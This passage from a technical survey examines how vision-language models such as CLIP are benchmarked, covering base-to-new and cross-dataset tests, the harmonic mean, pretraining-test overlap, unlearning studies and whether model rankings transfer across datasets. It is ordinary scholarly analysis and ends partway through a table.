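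**Domain generalisation test.** They used the same training on ImageNet but tested on four other datasets with ImageNet's classes. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs collected in the same way as the original ones. ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-R has 30,000 artworks, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that an earlier network got wrong. The last two cover only 200 of the classes. The test shows whether a gain survives when the things are the same but the pictures look different. (This test was already in the CoOp paper.)

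Some papers use "domain generalisation" for a different procedure. Li and colleagues describe it for five datasets, each containing several kinds of picture. PACS, for example, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. Researchers train on all kinds but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until they have tested on every kind. Zero-shot CLIP already reaches 96.2% on PACS, which leaves little room for improvement. On TerraIncognita, a set of animal pictures from different locations, it reaches only 33.4%, while the best method in the survey reaches 61.9%.

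### What CoCoOp showed

Zhou and colleagues introduced the base-to-new test because CoOp did badly on it. Averaged over the 11 datasets, CoOp was 13.4 points more accurate than plain CLIP on the base classes and 11.0 points less accurate on the new classes. Its four vectors helped it distinguish base classes such as arrival gate and cathedral, but made it worse at recognising new ones such as wind farm.

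To fix this, Zhou and colleagues proposed CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization). CoOp learns one set of vectors $v_1,\dots,v_4$ and uses it for every image. CoCoOp adds a small network $h$ that computes a correction from the image vector $f$, so that each vector becomes $v_m+h(f)$ and every image gets its own prompt. They expected prompts that depend on the image to specialise less in the training classes. Training is slow because the text encoder must process all the class names again for each image. CoCoOp also has 34,816 trainable parameters on ImageNet, compared with 2,048 for CoOp, so they checked whether size alone explained the improvement. When they gave CoOp 60 vectors, bringing it to 30,720 parameters, its accuracy on new ImageNet classes fell from 67.9% to 65.3%, while CoCoOp reached 70.4%.

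| Method | Base classes | New classes | Ten other datasets | Four ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 69.34% | 74.22% | 65.12% | 57.18% |
| CoOp | 82.69% | 63.22% | 63.88% | 59.28% |
| CoCoOp | 80.47% | 71.69% | 65.74% | 59.91% |

(All figures are for ViT-B/16. The averages in the last two columns come from Cui and colleagues' overview.)

CoOp's results on new classes show why several datasets are necessary. It lost accuracy on all 11 datasets, but on ImageNet the loss was only 0.3 points, alongside a gain of 4.0 on the base classes, so anyone who tested only there would have seen no problem. On the other datasets the loss ranged from 2 points for pets to 21 for human actions. The loss on ImageNet may be small because vectors that must suit its 500 base classes can't specialise as much as vectors that must suit five. CoOp's gains on base classes also varied, with a standard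 deviation of about 12 points across the datasets. The worked example in the previous section assumed 5 points, which is too low for CoOp.

CoCoOp recovered most of the accuracy that CoOp lost on new classes. On these classes, it beat CoOp on all 11 datasets but beat plain CLIP on only 4. On the aircraft dataset, it was still 12.6 points behind CLIP.

In the cross-dataset test, the 2022 paper compared CoCoOp only with CoOp, and CoCoOp scored 1.86 points higher. It left out plain CLIP, which scores 1.24 points higher than CoOp without any further training (1.27 points if we use another common figure for plain CLIP, 65.15%). CoOp did worse than plain CLIP on seven of the ten datasets, and the aircraft dataset, where it scored 6.4 points lower, accounts for about half of the total loss. Training on 16,000 labelled images therefore made the model slightly worse, on average, outside the task the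 images came from. CoCoOp scored 0.62 points higher than plain CLIP, and three quarters of that gain came from one dataset, SUN397.

Both methods do better on the domain generalisation test. CoOp beat plain CLIP on all four ImageNet variants, by 2.1 points on average, somewhat less than half its 4.8-point gain on ImageNet itself.

Changing more of the model can give a very different result. *One Last Attention for Your Vision-Language Model* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of fully fine-tuning the image encoder on all of ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 9 points on ImageNetV2, whose pictures closely resemble the training images, but fell by 12 on artworks and cartoons and by 13 on the photographs of ImageNet-A. A domain generalisation test with ImageNetV2 as its only target would have made this model look more robust.

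Later prompt-learning methods have done better than CoCoOp, but the pattern remains. Cui and colleagues compare 16 of them with plain CLIP. On new classes, six are worse than plain CLIP, and the best, CoPrompt, is 3.0 points better. CoPrompt gains 14.7 points on base classes. It is also the best in the cross-dataset test, with a gain of 1.9 points. ProGrad has the highest accuracy on ImageNet, which the methods trained on, and the lowest average on the ten other datasets.

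### The harmonic mean

A base-to-new test yields two numbers, and papers usually combine them into one. If $b$ is the accuracy on base classes and $n$ the accuracy on new classes, the harmonic mean is

$$H=\frac{2bn}{b+n}$$

The harmonic mean of base-class and new-class accuracy is never higher than their ordinary average, and it is lower when the two differ. A method with 100% accuracy on base classes and 20% on new ones would have an ordinary average of 60% and a harmonic mean of 33%. Papers use the harmonic mean so that a method can't get the best score by sacrificing accuracy on new classes for accuracy on base classes.

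How strong is the penalty in practice? Write $A$ for the ordinary average of $b$ and $n$, and $d$ for the difference between them. A little algebra gives

$$H=A-\frac{d^2}{4A}$$

For CoOp, $A$ is 72.96 and $d$ is 19.47, so the penalty is only 1.3 points and the harmonic mean is 71.66. Plain CLIP's harmonic mean is 71.70, so CoOp looks as good as plain CLIP by this measure even though it fails badly on half of the classes. When the difference between base and new classes is 10 points or less, the penalty is a few tenths of a point and the harmonic mean is nearly the ordinary average.

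RAda, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, shows what follows from this. CLIP compares an image vector with a class vector by multiplying them element by element and adding up the products. RAda adds one small layer at the end that learns a weight for each product before the sum. Plain CLIP is the special case in which every weight is 1, and an extra term in the training objective penalises weights for moving away from 1. With 16 images per base class and ViT-B/16, the results were:

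| | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 69.34% | 74.22% | 71.70% |
| RAda | 82.16% | 74.14% | 77.94% |
| Difference | +12.82 | −0.08 | +6.24 |

The harmonic mean rises by more than 6 points, and all of the rise comes from the base classes. On new classes, RAda only matches plain CLIP. Readers can't tell this from the 77.94 alone, because a method that left the base classes at 69.34% and raised the new ones to 89.0% would have the same harmonic mean. That method would be far better for a user who expects many new classes.

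Chen and colleagues say that RAda improves accuracy on the base classes without harming the new ones, which is true only on average. This is still an achievement, because most early methods did harm the new classes. It depends on the penalty on the weights, without which accuracy on new classes falls to 71.6%. RAda was worse than plain CLIP on the new classes of seven datasets, by 5.0 points on flowers, but a gain of 10.7 points on satellite images makes up for nearly all of these losses.

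The order of the calculation also affects the comparison. Papers first average $b$ and $n$ over the 11 datasets and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives a tie between plain CLIP and CoOp. Taking the harmonic mean for each dataset first and then averaging gives 71.6 for plain CLIP and 70.8 for CoOp.

### What the protocols leave out

In a base-to-new test, the model never has to choose between a base class and a new one. In use it does, for example when a shop adds new products and still sells the old ones. Suppose a photograph of a new product has a similarity of 0.26 to its own name, 0.24 to the closest other new name, and 0.28 to a base name that fine-tuning has favoured. The base-to-new test counts the photograph as correct because the base name isn't among the possible answers, but the model gets it wrong when all the names are in the list.

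Zhou and colleagues ran this harder test, with all the classes as possible answers. On average over the 11 datasets, plain CLIP scored 65.2%, CoOp 65.6% and CoCoOp 69.1%. All three results are well below what the separate scores would suggest, partly because a longer list of names makes any test harder. CoCoOp also had the highest harmonic mean of the separate scores, but CoOp was slightly behind plain CLIP on that measure. Chen and colleagues, like Cui and colleagues, report only the separate scores.

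The cross-dataset test and the usual domain generalisation test nearly always use ImageNet as the source. With 11 datasets there are 110 possible source-target pairs, and the standard cross-dataset test covers ten of them. ImageNet is also an unusually good source. It is large and varied, and Zhou and colleagues point out that its objects and dog breeds overlap with the content of Caltech101 and OxfordPets, where accuracy after transfer is high. Most people who fine-tune a model have something more like EuroSAT, a narrow dataset with a few hundred labelled images. The standard tests give little information about how much training on such a dataset damages a model's performance on others. The damage may be greater than with ImageNet, since Hwang and colleagues found large losses of robustness after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

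The backbone hardly varies. In Li and colleagues' survey, all 23 few-shot methods in the main comparison are labelled ViT-B/16. In terms of the earlier equation, these studies measure the gain $g_{dm}$ for eleven datasets $d$ but only one model $m$. They can show how much a method's gain varies across datasets, but adding more datasets cannot separate its average gain $\mu$ from the model effect $b_m$. An appendix to the CoCoOp paper suggests that the choice of backbone matters. Zhou and colleagues compared CoOp and CoCoOp on a different set of seven datasets with four image encoders. CoCoOp was 0.8 points ahead with ResNet-50, and CoOp was 0.6 points ahead with ViT-B/16.

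Because everyone uses the same datasets, backbone and number of images, authors can copy rival methods' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning them. This saves a lot of computing, but the copied numbers may not match. Cui and colleagues give CoOp 68.0% on new classes, nearly 5 points more than the CoCoOp paper does. In Chen and colleagues' table, CoOp and CLIP-Adapter have identical results for scenes, textures, satellite images and actions. This looks like a copying error, since CoOp's results there don't fit its average in the same table. The best four methods in Cui and colleagues' overview are close together, with harmonic means between 80.4 and 80.7.

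The protocols also assume that the test images are new to the model, which is doubtful for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

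## Is a benchmark dataset new to a model pretrained on the web?

Even in a zero-shot test, the classes may not be new to the model, because its pretraining data may have contained thousands of captioned pictures of them. For example, a test set might include a photograph of a boxer dog. If the pretraining data contains that same photograph, the score may overstate the model's accuracy on other pictures of boxers. If it contains similar photographs, the score is a fair estimate of accuracy on more photographs of that kind, but perhaps not on drawings. If it contains many varied pictures and captions of boxers, the score may be a poor estimate of accuracy on a breed that rarely appears on the web.

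### The same images

Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets to find images with a near-copy in CLIP's pretraining data. They then compared accuracy on each whole dataset with accuracy on the images that had no copy. If a share $q$ of the test images have copies, the copies inflate the score by

$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{clean}}=q\,(A_{\text{copies}}-A_{\text{clean}})$$

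The median $q$, the share of test images with copies in the pretraining data, was 2.2%. Even if a model got every copied image right and 60% of the others, the copies would add only 0.9 points to its accuracy. The largest measured inflation was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs where 12.1% of the images had copies. A dataset for guessing the country where a photograph was taken had the most copies, 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points. The copies' captions often didn't mention the location, so they did not reveal the country.

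With this method, nobody can check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. The comparison also assumes that the copied images are as hard as the rest. In a set of video frames, many of the images flagged as copies were black frames between scenes, and CLIP did about 20% worse on them. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the same assumption and reports that searching Google Images with pictures from ImageNetV2 found very similar or identical ones.

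Overlap is easier to count when the pretraining data is public. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for near-copies of benchmark images in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million web images. They found near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, 0.14% of ImageNet's test images and none of the 18,574 images in ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of 2.7% of ImageNet's test images, so a supervised model trained on ImageNet has seen near-copies of more of the test set than a zero-shot model pretrained on LAION-400M.

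Copied images are therefore a small problem for most benchmarks.

### Similar images

The pretraining data can contain many images very similar to a test image without containing a copy of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP image vectors. A CLIP model correctly classified 35% of sketches with no very similar image in the data, and up to 69% of sketches with a near-copy. This doesn't prove that the similar images caused the difference, because typical sketches might be both common on the web and easy to recognise.

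To find out, they measured each test image's similarity to its nearest ImageNet training image, then deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than that. This left web data that was no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.8%, compared with 50.2% before. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP kept most of its advantage.

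Removing the training images similar to those in any of the six test sets lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and cartoons, from 72.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy on the four sets of ordinary photographs changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

The limit removes the sketches of dogs that most resemble the test sketches of dogs, but it leaves millions of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, followed up on this. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and found that at least 6.4% of the pruned data, around 11 million images, were still renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, with different mixtures, and tested them on sets from which they had removed stray images of the wrong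 kind:

| Pretraining images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the pretraining data contains no drawings, CLIP's accuracy on drawings falls by more than half. The proportional drop was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs alone probably won't prevent it. The 2024 paper presents this as a challenge to the 2023 paper, but both results can be true. CLIP doesn't need near-copies of the test sketches in its pretraining data, but it needs many pictures in a similar style.

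The sketches and cartoons in the domain generalisation test differ from the fine-tuning data but not from CLIP's pretraining data. CoOp's 2-point gain on the ImageNet variants therefore shows that tuning on photographs did not harm an ability CLIP already had, but not that the gain would extend to a kind of picture that is rare on the web.

Radford and colleagues found almost no images in CLIP's pretraining data that resemble the handwritten digits of MNIST, a classic test set. CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. Printed digits are common on the web, so a common concept isn't enough when the images look unfamiliar.

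### Other styles and partial exposure

A model's pretraining data might lack sketches but include paintings and clip art. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by training small CLIP models on mixtures they controlled completely. They started with mostly photographs and added pictures in other styles, keeping the total size comparable. They always tested on sketches of the same set of classes:

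| Training mixture | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside the test set but among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that aren't among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

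Training on varied styles helps with a style missing from the training data, but it closes less than half of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%. Adding sketches of some classes slightly hurt accuracy on sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, assigning any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. The 36.9% result supports this, because the model can't learn that shortcut from sketches of classes outside the list of answers.

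A similar cause may explain why CoOp does worse on new classes after tuning on base classes. The pattern also held with other image encoders, other base datasets and SigLIP's training objective. But no mixture of other styles helped much with very crude line drawings, made in seconds.

### Familiar concepts

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examines how often a class must appear in the pretraining data for a model to recognise it. It counts how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appear in five public pretraining sets. Most of the concepts are class names, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth", or nouns from captions.

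They searched for each concept in both the captions and the images. They reduced caption words to their dictionary forms and looked for captions containing every word of the concept, and they ran an automatic tagging model on the images. Because captions are unreliable, only pairs where both the caption and the image matched counted towards the concept's frequency. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image had no concept in common.

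For all ten CLIP models they tested, accuracy on a concept rose with the logarithm of its frequency $n$:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\alpha+\beta\log_{10} n$$

If $\beta$ is 8 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a concept adds 8 points, and the next 8 points take another 90,000 pictures. This is the "exponential data" in the title. The same relation held for finding images that match a caption and for the quality ratings of pictures made by 24 image generators.

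Models may be more accurate on frequent concepts because those concepts are also easier. "Dog" is common and broad, while "wormsnake" is rare and hard to tell from other snakes. Frequent concepts may also have more pretraining images that closely resemble the test images. Two controls bear on these worries. Udandarao and colleagues took a set of 200 million images, deleted the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and retrained. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. They also examined models pretrained on 30 million computer-generated image-caption pairs, whose mix of concepts differs by design from the web's. The relation held there too, which makes it less likely to come from some peculiarity of the web.

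Neither control rules out differences in difficulty, since a rare snake is also hard to identify in a generated picture. The published trend lines are also averages over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, so a single concept can lie far from the line, and you can't determine a class's accuracy from its count in LAION.

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test of 130,000 images covering the 290 rarest concepts, including "eggnog" and "tropical kingbird". All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on this test than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although ImageNet has more than three times as many classes to choose from. The more capable models had smaller gaps. Many of the rare concepts are species that are hard to tell apart, so some of the gap is probably due to difficulty rather than rarity.

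Concept frequencies also correlate strongly between pretraining sets (0.63 to 0.97), even though the sets were assembled and filtered quite differently. A concept that is rare in one web dataset is likely to be rare in the others, probably including private ones.

### Removing classes from CLIP

The direct way to learn how much a benchmark score depends on pretraining is to remove the benchmark's classes from the pretraining data and retrain the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for the original CLIP, because its data is private. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) instead tried to remove the classes from the trained model, a procedure called unlearning. They were interested in few-shot learning of things that are new to the model, such as an emerging disease.

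Their procedure measures how much each weight $\theta_i$ matters for the classes to be removed ($F^{\text{forget}}_i$) and for other classes ($F^{\text{retain}}_i$), from how strongly the model's error reacts to that weight. If $F^{\text{forget}}_i$ is more than $\alpha$ times $F^{\text{retain}}_i$, the weight shrinks:

$$\theta_i\;\to\;\min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{F^{\text{retain}}_i}{F^{\text{forget}}_i},\,1\right)\theta_i$$

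For example, with $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=10$, a weight that matters 50 times more for dog breeds than for everything else shrinks to 1/50 of its size, while a weight that matters equally for both doesn't change.

Kravets and colleagues removed seven datasets this way, one at a time: dogs, cars, flowers, aircraft, birds, human actions, and the everyday objects of Caltech101. Accuracy on five other datasets, which they used only for checking, fell by less than 3% on a weighted average. They then trained 13 existing few-shot methods and a new one of their own, SEPRES, on 1 to 16 images per class. With four strengths of unlearning and three random seeds, this came to 5,880 runs. Here are some of the results for the mildest unlearning, averaged over datasets and numbers of images:

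| Method | Original CLIP | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| No training images | 62.3% | 3.5% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 65.4% | 4.4% |
| TaskRes (one learned correction per class) | 65.3% | 9.4% |
| CoOp | 71.4% | 15.3% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 74.9% | 19.2% |
| PromptSRC (prompt learning) | 74.7% | 20.1% |
| SEPRES | 75.4% | 56.4% |

The 13 existing methods averaged about 71% before unlearning and 13% after. Kravets and colleagues conclude that existing methods generalise poorly to classes absent from pretraining, and that the usual benchmarks hide this.

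The conclusion depends on whether unlearning removes the model's knowledge of the classes or damages the model in some other way. Kravets and colleagues report a zero-shot accuracy of 0.035, which would seem to show damage if it is a percentage, like the other rows of their table. Guessing would give about 0.8% on these datasets, and a model could do 20 times worse than that only if it recognised the classes and avoided their names.

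But the 0.035 is a fraction, so it means 3.5%, about four times chance. On Caltech101, the table lists 0.080 with no training images and 8.000 for CLIP-Adapter with one image per class. CLIP-Adapter hardly changes the model with so little data, which suggests that both numbers mean 8%. After the strongest unlearning, which also destroyed 90% of the model's other knowledge, the score is 0.008, which is chance when read as a fraction. So the zero-shot score is not evidence that the model suppresses the right answers.

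Other results in the paper do suggest damage. On Caltech101, low-rank fine-tuning and four prompt-learning methods all score between 17% and 19% with either 8 or 16 training images per class. On flowers, the same five methods score between 49% and 50% with 16 images per class. A model that simply lacked a concept should keep improving with more examples, and different methods should improve it by different amounts.

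A shared limit on accuracy looks more like a fault in the model that all the methods start from. Perhaps the unlearning pushed the text vectors of many class names so close together that no method relying on those names can separate them. TaskRes and SEPRES learn a separate correction for each class, and with 16 images per class on Caltech101 they reach 60% and 95%. On flowers, SEPRES gets 97.6% after unlearning and 97.5% without it, so the image encoder still separates the species. A truly new class would probably not have this problem, because the text encoder would normally give its name a distinct vector.

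Kravets and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out the dogs, the birds or the vehicles, and compared them with a model trained on all of ImageNet that had then unlearned the same group. Averaged over the 13 existing methods, few-shot accuracy on the missing group was 6.7% for the models never trained on it and 7.0% for the unlearned model. They take this as confirmation that a model that has unlearned a group behaves like one that was never trained on it.

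That agreement is weak evidence, because nearly every method did badly in both conditions. A difference did appear where scores were high enough to show one. With 16 images per class, SEPRES reached 42% on the unlearned model and 24% on the models that had never been trained on the group. The unlearned model had kept something useful, either traces of the removed classes or better general features from training on more images.

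It also did worse than the others before any few-shot training, scoring 4.3% against 6.0% on dogs and 4.3% against 8.2% on birds. This is a mild sign of suppression, because the scores should be about equal if unlearning only removed knowledge.

Part of the drop from 71.4% to 15.3% probably comes from the unlearning itself, so the drop doesn't measure how badly CoOp would do on new classes. The paper's data aren't enough to tell how large that part is. The results from models trained from scratch do support the weaker claim that few-shot scores depend heavily on what the model learned about the classes in pretraining. But those results may not apply to a full-sized CLIP, because a model trained only on ImageNet has far less general knowledge to build on.

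### Getting closer to new data

Pretraining data can't contain images made after it was collected. This is why Radford and colleagues found no overlap with the ObjectNet and Hateful Memes datasets. But those images may be in the pretraining data of a later model trained on a later crawl of the web. New images can also show familiar concepts. ObjectNet's classes are ordinary household objects, which are common in CLIP's pretraining data. Testing a model on a new concept requires something like a product that didn't exist at the time of the crawl.

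Private collections, such as a factory's photographs of its own faulty parts, also stay out of web pretraining data as long as they are kept off the web. They are often unusual in style, which makes them a harder test than ObjectNet. But other researchers can't check the scores, and private photographs of common objects such as bicycles still resemble those the model saw in pretraining.

When a model's pretraining data is open, researchers can measure its overlap with the test set. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) checked 25,417 test images against three public pretraining sets. A copy detector flagged 1,195 candidate pairs, but inspection by eye confirmed copies of only 15 test images. The paper lists those images and gives the scores of three models with and without them. *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers* (2023) instead deleted suspected copies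 of test images before pretraining, which removed at most 0.7% of its images. It used the same detector with the same threshold, so most of the deleted images may not have been copies, but losing so few does little harm.

Deleting copies of test images from the pretraining data protects only the test sets chosen in advance, as Radford and colleagues point out. If the pretraining data is open, you can also count how often each test class appears in it and report accuracy separately for common and rare classes. For a closed model such as OpenAI's CLIP, counts from LAION are a rough substitute, because concept frequencies are similar across web datasets.

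Training a model from scratch on data that excludes a chosen style or class gives the cleanest test of novelty. For a small CLIP model, this takes days on a machine with eight high-end GPUs, and the result applies only to that model, not to the one people use.

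## Does a finding on one dataset hold on another?

Suppose a paper reports 75% accuracy on ImageNet for method A and 71% for method B, and you want to sort satellite photographs. It is safer to expect A to beat B on your photographs than to expect A to get about 75%, because a harder dataset can lower both scores, say to 52% and 49%, without changing their order. In terms of the earlier equation for gains, the ranking carries over whenever A's gain over B stays positive, however much it shrinks.

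Accuracy usually doesn't carry over, and hardly anyone disputes that. The evidence on rankings is mixed.

### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a version of ImageNet that differed only in its photographs. They collected pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's pictures came from, and kept to uploads from a similar period. Crowd workers then followed the original instructions to pick out the pictures that showed each class. The domain generalisation test uses the resulting dataset, ImageNetV2.

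They ran dozens of existing classifiers on it, from pre-deep-learning systems to the best networks of 2018. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the order barely changed. ResNet-152 went from 78.3% to 67.0% and stayed in 21st place. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th. The biggest changes near the top were among models that were almost tied. The leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. A straight line fits the results well:

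$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2$$

Because the slope is above 1, two models that were 10 points apart on the old images are about 11 points apart on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to the choice of images rather than to years of tuning models on the same test images. If tuning were the cause, the newest models, which had benefited from it most, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the others. From the same pool of Flickr pictures, the researchers built three correctly labelled test sets that differed in how readily crowd workers had picked the images. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the least agreement among workers and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most. That 14-point spread is about as large as the spread between all the convolutional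 networks they tested that came after AlexNet. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on details of how the test set was assembled, which papers that use the dataset rarely discuss.

Recht and colleagues also sketch a simple model that would produce this pattern. Give each classifier $j$ a skill $s_j$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy is

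$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

With $\sigma=1$, two classifiers with skills of 1.2 and 1.0 score 80.2% and 76.0% on a test set with $\mu=0$, and 69.0% and 63.8% on a harder set with $\mu=0.5$. Both lose 11 or 12 points, but their order stays the same and the gap widens a little, much as it did on the real images.

The order of the classifiers can't change in this model because each classifier has a single skill that applies to every image. If one classifier is better on animals and another on tissue slides, the model would need at least two skills for each, and which classifier is more accurate would depend on the images. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration. Their data are all photographs of the same 1,000 classes, so they couldn't show whether a single skill is enough elsewhere.

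### A dataset unlike ImageNet

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much bigger change in *ImageNot*. They chose 1,000 nouns that don't overlap with ImageNet's classes, and for each noun collected 1,000 web images from LAION-5B whose captions resembled the noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so many are wrong. ImageNot and ImageNet look different enough that a network trained to tell them apart was right 97% of the time.

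They then trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to recent transformers and convolutional networks. They fixed the tuning budget in advance and gave every architecture the same one, because they knew which ranking to expect and could otherwise have kept tuning a model until it reached its expected rank.

The best model got about 60% on ImageNot, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, and AlexNet got about 40%, compared with 57%. All nine architectures ranked in the same order on both datasets.

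The models' relative gains over AlexNet carried over from ImageNet to ImageNot, but their gains in percentage points did not. The best model's accuracy is 28 points higher than AlexNet's on ImageNet and about 20 points higher on ImageNot, but on both datasets it gets about 1.5 times as many images right as AlexNet. Across the nine models, these ratios to AlexNet have a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

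Freiesleben and Zezulka cite this result to support their view that rankings mostly carry over. Hardt concludes more generally, in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that rankings, as opposed to scores, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, a benchmark succeeds if it shows which of two models is better, even if their scores are valid only for that benchmark.

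### Six practical datasets

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose datasets that people had collected to solve practical problems. The datasets included wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras, retina scans for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, microscope images of proteins, pictures of skin lesions and diseased cassava leaves, and satellite images (the EuroSAT dataset from the earlier table). Fang and colleagues took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and fine-tuned each one on each dataset, tuning the training settings extensively.

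If you include the weakest networks, such as AlexNet, networks that score higher on ImageNet also do better on all six datasets. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, this relationship nearly disappears. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the practical dataset for each extra point on ImageNet. The rank correlation compares the order of all 19 networks on the two datasets, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. The last two columns compare VGG-16 (2014) with EfficientNet B4 (2019), which scores exactly 10 points higher on ImageNet. Each dataset has its own scoring rule, and scores are scaled to 100.

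| Dataset | Slope above 70% | Rank correlation with ImageNet | VGG-16 | EfficientNet B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 0.11 | 0.58 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| Retina scans | 0.01 | 0.30 | 92.9 | 92.1 |
| Protein microscopy | 0.29 | 0.65 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Skin lesions | 0.05 | 0.77 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.52 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Satellite images | 0.00 | 0.47 | 98.9 | 98.7 |

VGG-16 comes out ahead on four of the six. Most of those margins are too small to mean much, but the 2.4 points on the wildlife pictures are probably real, since the test set has more than 15,000 images. (The cameras take bursts of nearly identical pictures, so 15,000 images carry less information than they would if they were independent.)

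A flat line can mean that better models fail to transfer, or that the task has no room left for improvement. The second explanation is likely for the satellite images, where most of the networks are above 99%. Fang and colleagues could rule it out for the retina scans because that dataset comes from a public competition. They entered three of their own networks with heavier augmentation (random changes to the training images), extra data and larger images. ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890, while a single network in the winning team's entry scored 0.927. There was still plenty of room to improve on this dataset, but using a better ImageNet architecture didn't help.

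Earlier work had found that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on other datasets well, and Fang and colleagues reproduced that result with their own setup for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The datasets, rather than the method, therefore seem to make the difference. They found that all 12 datasets in the earlier work consisted mainly of pictures from the web. They conjecture that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy well on other web datasets but poorly on images from other sources.

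Eight of the 11 standard datasets in the fine-tuning literature are on that list of 12, and ImageNet also came from the web. If a method outperforms others on most of the 11, that mostly shows it works on pictures people post online.

Some of the data behind the conjecture don't fit it, though. Newer networks did help on the wildlife pictures, which don't come from the web. They helped most on the protein images, which are the least like ImageNet of all the datasets by a standard measure of distance between image collections. They hardly helped on the cassava leaves, which are ordinary photographs. You can't reliably predict from the pictures whether a ranking will carry over.

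### Few-shot methods on distant images

The networks in these studies are ordinary image classifiers. For CLIP-type models, the closest equivalent to Fang and colleagues' test is in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* (2026). Chen, Zhang and colleagues assembled seven datasets unlike everyday photographs: skin diseases, tissue slides, retina scans, satellite scenes, defects in rolled steel, crop pests and galaxies. Zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder averages 17.5% accuracy on them, according to the preprint. It does about as well as guessing on the tissue slides, retina scans and steel defects.

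They compared their own few-shot method, CoMuCo, with eight others. With the ResNet-50 encoder and 16 images per class, CoMuCo beat the best rival by 0.8 points on ImageNet, 4.2 on crop pests and 19.8 on the aircraft dataset. With ViT-B/16, the margins were 1.1, 4.8 and 8.7. Because they also proposed a new set of datasets, they had an interest in choosing ones that suit CoMuCo, but the aircraft dataset is one of the standard 11. If they had tested only on ImageNet, the best methods would have looked practically equal.

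In CoMuCo's case the order held and the margin changed. A test of its components shows the order changing too. CoMuCo combines two ways of adapting CLIP's image encoder. One retrains only the final module, and the other changes the encoder more extensively. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried each alone, with 16 images per class:

| | ImageNet | Car models | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 58.2% | 55.6% | 13.9% |
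| Retraining the final module | 65.4% | 79.3% | 51.2% |
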